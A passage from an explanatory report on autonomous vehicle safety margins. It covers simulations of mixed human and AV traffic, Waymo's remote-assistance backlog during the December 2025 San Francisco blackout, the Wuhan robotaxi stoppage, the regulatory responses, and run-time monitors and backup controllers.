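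The IDM represents the human drivers in this study and some of the AVs in Yagyu's, so the two sets of results are not comparable even where the shares are the same. Assumptions about reaction time also matter. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds for AVs and 1.5 seconds for people. This assumption gives AVs a large advantage, and an AV that waits until it is sure would lose some of it.

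#### Where a few AVs make traffic worse

The most striking loss when AVs are a small share of traffic comes from *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Ahnan and Yun, 2026), which simulated a three-lane toll road in Jakarta where all the AVs drove cautiously.

| Share of AVs | Average speed | Vehicles carried | Average delay | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
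| 0% | 47 km/h | 1,294 | 54 s | 357 m |
| 10% | 28 km/h | 1,074 | 91 s | 472 m |
| 40% | 32 km/h | 1,423 | 55 s | 310 m |
| 90% | 40 km/h | 3,118 | 16 s | 147 m |
| 100% | 63 km/h | 4,318 | 20 s | – |

These figures suggest that cautious AVs make a city's traffic worse before they improve it. However, the simulated human drivers kept a time gap of 5 seconds, about three and a half times the gap in the worked example. At 25 metres per second, a lane of such drivers could carry only about 680 vehicles an hour. Much of the gain at high AV shares may therefore come from removing implausibly slow human traffic.

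The loss at 10 per cent is harder to explain. If longer gaps had caused the whole 17 per cent drop in vehicles carried, each AV would have needed a gap of nearly 16 seconds at that speed. Something else must have contributed, perhaps lane changes near the ramps. Ahnan and Yun attribute the drop to cautious AVs interacting with unpredictable people, but they did not vary the AVs' caution separately to test this.

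#### Where the benefit levels off or comes late

In other simulations, the share of AVs matters less than whether they communicate. If a car ahead transmits that it is braking, the follower can respond sooner and keep a shorter gap. *Potential impact of autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic* (Andreotti, Selpi and Boyraz, 2023) cites a study by Olia and colleagues in which communicating AVs raised motorway capacity significantly once they made up more than 30 per cent of traffic, while AVs that did not communicate had little effect even at high shares.

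Some benefits appear only when AVs are in the majority. In a second set of simulations, Yagyu made human drivers slow to start after each stop. At some traffic densities, a jam then persists even though the same number of vehicles could flow freely if no jam had formed. The difference in flow between the jammed and free states stayed about the same until AVs made up 40 per cent of traffic. It fell clearly only above 60 per cent and disappeared when every vehicle was automated. Even in this simple model, the benefit does not grow steadily with the share of AVs, so gradual improvement is a poor assumption for planning.

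#### Do conflicts peak in the middle?

Near misses could be most common at intermediate AV shares if they happen more often between a person and an AV than between two people or two AVs. When vehicles mix at random and a fraction p are AVs, the fraction of neighbouring pairs with one of each is 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent when AVs make up 10 per cent of traffic and 50 per cent when they make up half. Suppose a mixed pair has 1.5 times as many near misses as two human drivers, and two AVs have 0.3 times as many. The total, relative to all-human traffic, is then 1 + p − 1.7p². It peaks at 15 per cent above the all-human level when AVs make up about 30 per cent of traffic, and falls below the all-human level only once they pass 59 per cent.

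Those ratios are invented, and published results do not yet confirm such a peak. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) simulated a two-lane roundabout and found that post-encroachment time (PET) fell below the safe limit in 3.2 per cent of cases with half AVs and 1.0 per cent with all AVs. A peak near the middle would produce this pattern, but so would a steady decline from a higher all-human rate. Two studies that Andreotti and colleagues cite point towards a decline. In one, a junction with traffic lights had 20 to 65 per cent fewer conflicts when AVs made up between half and all of the traffic. In the other, ACC made no significant difference at low shares but reduced conflicts considerably at higher ones.

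The choice of model for human drivers can also distort these counts. Andreotti and colleagues rejected the IDM for their simulation of Gothenburg because earlier work there had found that it produced more conflicts during lane changes than real traffic does. A study that uses the IDM for human drivers may therefore exaggerate how many conflicts AVs prevent.

### How much risk would it take to match human flow?

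At 25 metres per second, a human driver's 1.4-second gap is 35 metres. The AV in the first RSS example needs 40.5 metres because it allows for the vehicle ahead braking at 1g. With the same brakes and response time, the AV could match the traffic flow of human drivers only by assuming that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than about 0.85g. Few vehicles brake harder than that, so the added risk on each trip is small, but the AV would be relying on a limit that some cars can exceed.

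The longer gap doesn't bring the risk to zero either. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the robotic uncertainty of fully autonomous traffic*, point out that sensors and controls always have some error, so even a driving strategy that is collision-free in theory has a small chance of a collision in practice. If 30 AVs on a kilometre of lane each update their controls ten times a second, they make 1.08 million updates an hour. If one update in a billion led to a collision, that kilometre would have one about every 900 hours.

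Li and colleagues combine flow and risk in a single measure, the expected capacity of a lane when collisions sometimes block it:

expected capacity = (1 − λ) × normal capacity

Here λ is the probability that the lane is blocked at any given time. A shorter gap raises both the normal capacity and λ, so shortening the gap past some point reduces the flow.

Shorter gaps may become unsafe long before they reduce the number of vehicles a lane carries. Cutting the gap from 1.4 to 1 second raises normal capacity from about 2,140 to 2,810 vehicles an hour. The lane could then be blocked for almost 24 per cent of the time before it carried fewer vehicles than it did with the longer gap. This measure includes collisions only as lost time, so a road authority that tried to maximise it would accept many crashes unless it also set a limit on them. It therefore matters that Li and colleagues consider goals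 dominated by safety as well as those based on flow. Their model covers one lane with only AVs and assumes string-stable traffic, but none of the commercial ACC systems was string stable.

The right compromise also depends on whether the other vehicles are automated. Andreotti and colleagues simulated more than 20 kilometres of fast roads in Gothenburg, using traffic counts from 2002 and 2019, and varied how the AVs braked, chose their speed and changed lanes. The settings that improved safety and flow in fully automated traffic differed from those that did so in mixed traffic. The researchers conclude that AVs need to be able to switch between two driving styles. But an AV that switches has to judge the surrounding traffic correctly, just as one that adjusts its gap to the weather has to judge the road conditions.

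### When a traffic effect becomes a safety effect

Slower traffic is mainly an inconvenience, but it can be dangerous when drivers meet it unexpectedly. Suppose a queue forms because the lane has lost capacity, and its last car is moving at 5 metres per second. A driver who approaches at 25 metres per second and notices that car from 100 metres away has a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds and can match its speed by braking at 2 metres per second squared. If the driver looks away for two seconds before braking, the distance falls to 60 metres and the braking needed rises to 3.3 metres per second squared. Long gaps between cars already in the queue don't help the approaching driver.

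Low speed and long gaps also have different effects on other vehicles. An AV that keeps a long gap but matches the speed of traffic doesn't force anyone behind it to overtake. An AV driving at 20 metres per second is a moving bottleneck in a lane where 1,800 vehicles an hour travel at 25 metres per second. At that flow there are 20 vehicles on each kilometre, and they gain 18 kilometres on the AV every hour, so about 360 an hour catch up with it. Each one has to slow down or change lanes, and a lane change can force a vehicle in the next lane to brake, even though the AV's own margin may remain intact.

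Caution can also make the traffic behind safer. A vehicle that absorbs a wave spares the drivers behind it some hard braking, as the ring experiments showed. The effect of a long gap on safety therefore depends on how busy the road is, how the vehicle uses the gap, and whether other drivers can go around it.

### What has happened only in simulation

The evidence on how capacity and conflicts change as the share of cautious AVs rises comes from models, as does the evidence on AVs that adapt their driving style to the traffic. None of the field tests of ACC and wave smoothing measured those changes in capacity or conflicts.

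Researchers have little of the data they need to build better models. In *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles' Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024) tried to estimate how often AVs have accidents across a city, but found little reliable data because so few AVs were on the road. Waymo's cars have since driven much further, but on streets where AVs are still a small minority. Joe-Wong and colleagues also warn that safety findings from one place are difficult to apply to another, because traffic depends heavily on road layout. The same share of cautious AVs could therefore cause queues in one city but not in another.

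## What happens when a whole fleet stops to be safe?

Longer gaps reduce a road's capacity gradually, as more AVs join the traffic. A rule to stop under uncertainty can block streets within minutes if one event triggers it in many cars at once. This happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Three months later, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, apparently for a different reason.

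### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so the car halts and takes turns with other traffic. Sometimes the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo says this caused no notable problems for the first few hours of the power outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55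 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, so many requests came in a short time that they created a backlog.

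Waymo also recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congested merges. If all of them had happened at dark signals, the rate would have been roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings. The true rate is lower, but the published figures don't show by how much. Both the stops and the 7,000 crossings can be accurate counts, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed presumably counts as a success.

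The San Francisco County Transportation Authority said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted stops as cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

### Why the requests arrive together

For a single car, requesting help is sensible because a minute's wait does little harm, while a wrong decision at a dark junction could cause a crash. This tradeoff changes when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

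Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes 0.2 requests an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 3.3 operators busy on average. If a blackout raises the rate to 6 requests per car an hour, the work grows to 6,000 minutes an hour, and the company needs 100 operators.

Ten operators, each taking one minute to answer a request, would be more than enough for the company on a normal day. In the blackout, they can answer 10 requests a minute while 100 arrive. After five minutes, more than a third of the fleet would be stationary. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 900 cars are stationary and only 100 are driving. Each new request then waits about an hour and a half.

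On a normal day, requests for operator help are mostly independent. A delivery van blocks one car, and roadworks stop another across town. Busy and quiet moments tend to cancel out, so a large fleet needs fewer operators per car than a small one. In a blackout, the requests are correlated because they have the same cause. A large fleet then loses this advantage, since every extra car may send the same request at the same time.

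The stopped cars are also close together, at junctions where traffic is already bad. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. If seven cars stand in a line and the front one gets its answer last, the six behind it can't move until then, even though they already have their answers. Smith suspects that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself.

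### How many remote staff does a fleet need?

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) estimated how many remote supervisors would be needed for one difficult manoeuvre, merging on a motorway. Its method, DISCES, used counts from road sensors to reconstruct a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. A merging AV needed a supervisor if it and a vehicle in the lane it was joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds at maximum acceleration. The table shows the results for AVs that do not communicate with each other.

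| County | Share of AVs | Supervisors busy on average | Most needed at once | Most needed with one per AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 25% | 7.2 | 24 | 3,406 |
| | 75% | 21.5 | 59 | 10,025 |
| San Bernardino | 25% | 5.7 | 22 | 3,400 |
| | 75% | 17.0 | 49 | 10,171 |
| Los Angeles | 25% | 8.1 | 32 | 5,067 |
| | 75% | 24.2 | 67 | 15,329 |

Supervising only the risky merges needed over 99 per cent fewer people than giving every AV its own supervisor. When the share of AVs tripled, the average workload tripled too, but the peak only slightly more than doubled. A large fleet has this advantage as long as requests are independent.

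When AVs communicated and made room for each other, the peak fell further, from 67 to 38 in Los Angeles at the 75 per cent share. A single team for all three counties also needed fewer people than three separate teams, and the saving grew as the required reliability rose.

To plan for longer periods, Hickert and colleagues use a standard formula for the share of requests that arrive when every operator is busy:

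P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of operators, and a is the average number who would be busy if every request could be answered immediately. For the 1,000 cars in the earlier example, a is 3.3 on a normal day, and ten operators would fail to answer about one request in 600 immediately. In the blackout a is 100, and they would fail to answer 90 per cent immediately. A company that sized its team from normal days would therefore expect excellent service and have no warning that it would collapse in a blackout.

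The DISCES results come from a normal day, Wednesday 1 August 2018, and Hickert and colleagues leave days with unusual traffic to future work. At the 25 per cent share, the peak was three to four times the average, while the blackout in the example multiplies the workload by 30. Combining teams also helps less in a disaster, because an earthquake or storm can affect neighbouring counties at the same time. The study doesn't account for breaks or the time operators need between tasks.

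Normal demand may also be higher than in the example. Hickert and colleagues cite reports that Cruise's robotaxis needed remote help every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco, which at an average of 10 mph is two to four requests per car each hour. They also cite reports that staff answered 98 per cent of requests within three seconds, but fast answers on normal days do not prove that a company could cope with a surge.

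### What the critics say, and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, one of the engineers who proposed dividing the operational design domain into smaller regions, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure". He did not blame the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew a similar conclusion in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She wants federal rules that guarantee backup staff in a catastrophe, because remote staff exist to help when the system does not respond as it should.

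Smith criticizes the car itself, doubting that a pause in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. If a car waits there for help when a human driver would not, he would arguably classify it as level 3 automation, which relies on a human to take over, instead of level 4, which does not. On this view, hiring more operators would leave the underlying problem unsolved, because the car should be able to get out of the way without them.

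Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests and cross intersections "more decisively".

In the example, ten operators can answer 600 requests an hour, or 0.6 per car. The software would have to cut the blackout rate by 90 per cent for them to keep up, and by 95 per cent if the fleet doubled but the team stayed the same size. The early alert could help the company take cars off the road before the queue grows, though the alert itself would not reduce the number of requests.

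When cars send fewer requests, remote workers also check fewer of their decisions in the conditions for which Waymo introduced those checks. The change may well be worthwhile, but an outsider can't judge that without knowing how often remote workers told a car at a dark signal not to go, and neither of Waymo's accounts includes that number.

### Blocked emergency vehicles

San Francisco's transport agency replied to Waymo on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department.

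Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews. At 5.14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to a street south of the city centre, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The third case began at 5.32 p.m. with a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit. At 5.53, a dispatcher who had called for the car's removal was still on hold.

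Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline is supposed to help when a stopped car is in the way, but the same event overloaded both the hotline and the remote staff. It had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

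SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving AVs between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending passenger trips did not clear the cars that had already stopped, and the rest still had to reach a parking space or a depot. Some depots may have been little use, because power cuts had affected Waymo's facilities that afternoon.

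SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the AVs from that of the blackout in its records. Emergency calls rose by about 40 per cent, and the large majority were unrelated to AVs. But staff were too busy to record every blocked vehicle.

Waymo gave a different account. Its representative told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while SFMTA counted at least four such incidents. The car at the substation blocked firefighters more than two hours before requests surged, so the later backlog cannot explain that obstruction.

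Accounts also differ on why Waymo suspended its service. Waymo says it acted because of street conditions. GSMinfo reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, demanded the suspension in a message to Waymo's co-chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes a text he sent at 5.46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended the service nine minutes later, which is consistent with either account.

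City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March 2026. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* quotes a Waymo manager taking "full responsibility for the communication gaps". SFCTA reports that the company apologised but would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators its fleet had, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can repeat the staffing calculation for the real fleet.

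### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the cars could not move, that police blamed a "system failure", and that a traffic officer said at least 100 were affected.

Some passengers were stranded among fast-moving traffic. One told Chinese media that a screen in the car displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. AP reported that nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads instead of pulling over. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan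 exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended.

In San Francisco, the cars that stopped could still drive, but they were working as designed because their software was programmed to wait for confirmation. In Wuhan, the police statement and the message on the screen both point to a technical fault. But a fault can also stop a car by triggering a cautious rule, for example if its designers programmed it to stop whenever it loses contact with a server.

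It is unclear whether that happened in Wuhan. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the cause was still under investigation on 3 April and that Apollo Go had not formally responded. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026), published later on an investor website, attributes the halt to a failure of the company's cloud system and says that China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving on 29 April. The police statements and news reports of that week don't firmly support either claim.

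The right remedy depends on the cause. Fewer confirmation requests would have helped in San Francisco but would not help a car that cannot move. Extra remote staff would not help if the connection to them had failed. A backup system in each car that could pull it over might have helped in both cities, unless the fault disabled that system too.

### New rules and requests

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans from AV companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Companies would test these plans in exercises with local agencies and disclose how many times their cars stopped, where, and for how long. Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential and told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules should address.

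The CPUC has not ordered such plans in its decisions on Waymo's service so far. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, measures to limit disruption and messages to riders. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion into more of the state on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout and objected that stopped Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that this was outside the scope of their review, so the approval is not a finding that the fleet could handle another blackout. They reasoned that road safety is a matter for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and that wider policy belongs in a separate rulemaking.

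The DMV can now act more selectively. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April let it restrict part of a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. The DMV imposed such a restriction on 11 November, when it barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to cars repeatedly entering construction zones. Soon after the blackout, the DMV also said it was drafting standards for the safety and responsiveness of remote drivers.

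City officials expect Waymo to follow the rules on communicating with first responders in AB 1777, a state law that covers emergency access, and to keep its cars out of areas that emergency services have closed off electronically. The city sent two of these electronic closure messages about the Grant Avenue fire, at 5.32 and 5.37 p.m., but a Waymo still blocked the street. Such messages cannot help if a car is already in the area and waiting for permission to move.

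Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved training for hotline staff and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo.

### Has anything tested the changes?

The first large disruption after the hearing came on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. A battery reserve is also a safety margin, and one traffic jam used it up in several cars at once. The fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have kept more cars away. Barmann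 (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Lurie raised the disruption with the state.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Fewer cars seem to have got stuck than in December, which suggests reducing the fleet early helps, though the storm may simply have been an easier problem.

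Neither event put hundreds of cars in front of dark signals, so the blackout software has apparently not faced another outage on that scale. A company also has time to withdraw its cars when an event is forecast, but not when a substation catches fire. Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Smith points out that if an outage also cut wireless communications, the cars could not receive remote help, however many operators were on duty.

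## What must stand beside a margin, and how much does it add?

Remote staff are one safeguard behind an AV's margin, but the San Francisco blackout overloaded them when the cars most needed help. Other safeguards are built into the vehicle or are decisions about where and when it runs. Each deals with a different way a margin can fail.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run-time monitor | Conditions no longer match those behind the margin |
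| Adjustable margin | Grip, visibility or traffic changes by an amount the software can measure |
| Independent sensing and braking | A broken part leaves the vehicle unable to keep its gap |
| Simple backup controller | The main software misses a hazard or plans a dangerous move |
| Fallback manoeuvre that suits the location | The stop itself endangers other people |
| Restrictions on the fleet | A known condition defeats several safeguards, or many vehicles, at once |

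### Detecting that conditions have changed

A run-time monitor is software that checks during the drive whether the vehicle is still in conditions it can handle. The simplest kind compares measurements such as rainfall with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that these limits, which are set for the whole vehicle, do not always match the limits of its software's training data.

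An out-of-distribution monitor looks for changes that cross no listed limit, such as the new electric scooters. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, do this by tracking how wrong the vehicle's predictions of other road users turn out to be. Their software groups the errors into blocks and calculates a number D for how much each block differs from the errors in the training data. It then updates a running total:

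new total = max(0, old total + D − ζ)

Subtracting the allowance ζ from each block's D keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 1, blocks with a D of 0.1 keep the total at zero, while blocks with a D of 0.6 add 0.4 each and trigger the alarm at the third block.

Guo and Su tested the monitor on three sets of recorded driving. With its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the shifts, the monitor raised false alarms in 24 per cent of normal cases on motorways, 31 per cent on mixed urban roads and 39 per cent in dense, unstructured city traffic. The next best method had false alarm rates of 36, 43 and 51 per cent.

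These rates are too high for a rule that stops the car at every alarm. If a real shift affects one case in 1,000, a monitor with 95 per cent detection and 24 per cent false alarms raises about 250 false alarms for each correct one. A milder response, such as a longer gap, is more practical, but the vehicle would then keep that gap for much of the day.

The alarm also comes late, because the predictions have to go wrong first. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a similar monitor took an average of 8.2 time steps to detect a change whose form it was given in advance, and 12.4 steps to detect an unknown one. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a car at 25 metres per second travels 31 metres in 12.4 steps.

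Other monitors are designed to detect a specific failure. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor meant to detect when lidar object-detection software has missed a road user ahead. It reads that software's internal signals over several successive snapshots. In 150 test drives of 20 seconds each, the object-detection software missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 snapshots.

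| Misses caught | False alarms among snapshots without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 90 per cent setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 4,100 of the 6,019 snapshots, and only about 830 of those alarms would be correct. The object detector's own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more objects to miss and more that are easy to detect. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that needs little computation, and do not claim that it can ensure safety on its own.

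Warnings in production cars have gaps too. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied lane-keeping assistance, a form of driver assistance rather than automated driving. They compared the lane-detection display in 13 car models with the confidence of a separate camera system during about 11 hours of difficult driving. They estimated that the display reported a lost lane in 47 per cent of the seconds when markings were hard to see, and in 16 per cent of the other seconds. In half of the periods when the camera system's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more, the display never reported a problem. The one Honda model in the sample failed to report a problem in only 10 per cent of such periods, which suggests that more complete warnings are feasible.

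#### Acting on the alarm

An imperfect monitor can still prevent crashes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates whether the vehicle's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. On recorded drives, it detected 34 to 54 per cent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planning software, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent with one every 30 seconds.

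When they then connected the monitor to the brakes in simulated emergencies, the collision rate fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. It fell almost to zero when the obstacle was stationary, but only from 85.2 to 55.6 per cent when another vehicle approached head-on, because a stopped car is still in the other vehicle's path. The test included only emergencies, so it could not measure how often the monitor would trigger the brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic.

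### Adjusting the margin to the conditions

A monitor that measures how far conditions have changed can also set the size of the margin. The divided ODD does this in steps, with separate limits for each region. Groß and colleagues, whose platooning simulation cut following distances by estimating the leader's friction, describe two ways to handle an uncertain estimate. The system can use the estimate when it is certain enough and the worst-case value otherwise, or it can use a cautious value from the plausible range. Under the second method, if the leader's friction has a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding 0.6 and a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 0.8, a developer who accepts a one-in-a-million risk sets the gap for 0.8.

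The accepted risk has to cover every uncertain quantity. If five estimates share an accepted risk of one in a million equally, each may be wrong only once in five million. Groß and colleagues also consider accepting more uncertainty when a crash would be less severe, for example at very low speed. They note that the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 forbids developers from dividing situations so finely that each seems to need less protection.

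In the 2026 VLM-CASE simulations, only the adaptive controller succeeded in every run, which is the clearest recent evidence that adjustment helps. The system's camera model was 99 per cent accurate after tuning, so at one label every two seconds, it would be wrong about once every 200 seconds. Labelling a dry road as snowy only makes the car needlessly slow, but labelling a snowy road as dry is dangerous because it removes the protection. The overall accuracy figure does not separate these errors.

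Developers can adjust detection in the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a different confidence threshold for each type of weather, so that a camera system accepts weaker evidence of an object in fog. The system then detects more real objects but also reports more false ones. Evidence for choosing the thresholds is scarce, as one established set of real foggy scenes contains only 101 images. A system that made no errors in 101 independent cases could still have a true error rate of almost 3 per cent.

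Adjusting a margin in advance is better than adjusting it after failures, as adaptive conformal inference does. But both methods only change how much room the vehicle is set to keep. If its brakes fail or it doesn't detect an obstacle, calculating a longer gap may make no difference.

### A second way to sense and brake

Independent sensing protects against a fault in one sensor or in the software that interprets its data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen test car whose monitor compares the objects detected by camera with those detected by lidar. A mismatch prompts a safe response even if each set of results looks plausible on its own. Radar can add a third measurement. Groß and colleagues note that it already provides reliable distances for adaptive cruise control in production cars.

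The developer must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. Suppose two sensors err independently, each missing one obstacle in 1,000 and reporting one false obstacle per 1,000 kilometres. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes unnecessarily about twice per 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses about one obstacle in 500.

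A second brake actuator protects against failure of the first but does not add grip, because both act through the same tyres on the same road.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture guards against mistakes by the main driving software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance main controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when necessary. The main controller can then use neural networks, provided the monitor always switches early enough for the simple controller to succeed.

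*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to obstacles that the main software fails to detect. A classical lidar algorithm runs beside the neural network. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, for example, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high up to 40 metres away, but one 0.4 metres high only up to 20 metres away.

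That distance limits the vehicle's speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from about 69 km/h, but within 20 metres only from about 46 km/h. The backup is therefore also a margin, but it no longer depends on the neural network detecting the obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose main software ignored a parked obstacle, and ran each test ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time without the backup and stopped every time with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no threat, an earlier version of the backup still stopped the car in nine of the ten runs. A new version that used the main software's lane detection stopped it in three. In the runs where the car kept going, both versions lengthened the trip from 10.5 seconds to roughly 15.

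Another change lets the backup send the obstacle's position to the main planner before taking over. With this change, the car completed 29 of 39 trips in a separate simulation by changing lanes in time. This works only if the planner responds early enough.

The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away and that the sensors and brakes work, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from the side. The case for the backup depends mainly on the proof, since ten runs without a collision would be weak evidence alone.

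A backup also restricts the main controller to situations from which the backup can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) widen this range of situations by choosing among several backup controllers according to the context. Their mobile robot remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults, in simulation and on real hardware.

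### Where to stop, and where not to drive

A backup that can only brake may leave the car in a live lane, as happened to the Waymo on US 101. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that when a fallback manoeuvre happens and how the vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault. A car on a motorway may need enough working sensors and steering to reach the next exit, while a shuttle on a quiet street can often stop where it is. After a collision, the car first has to find out whether anyone is underneath it.

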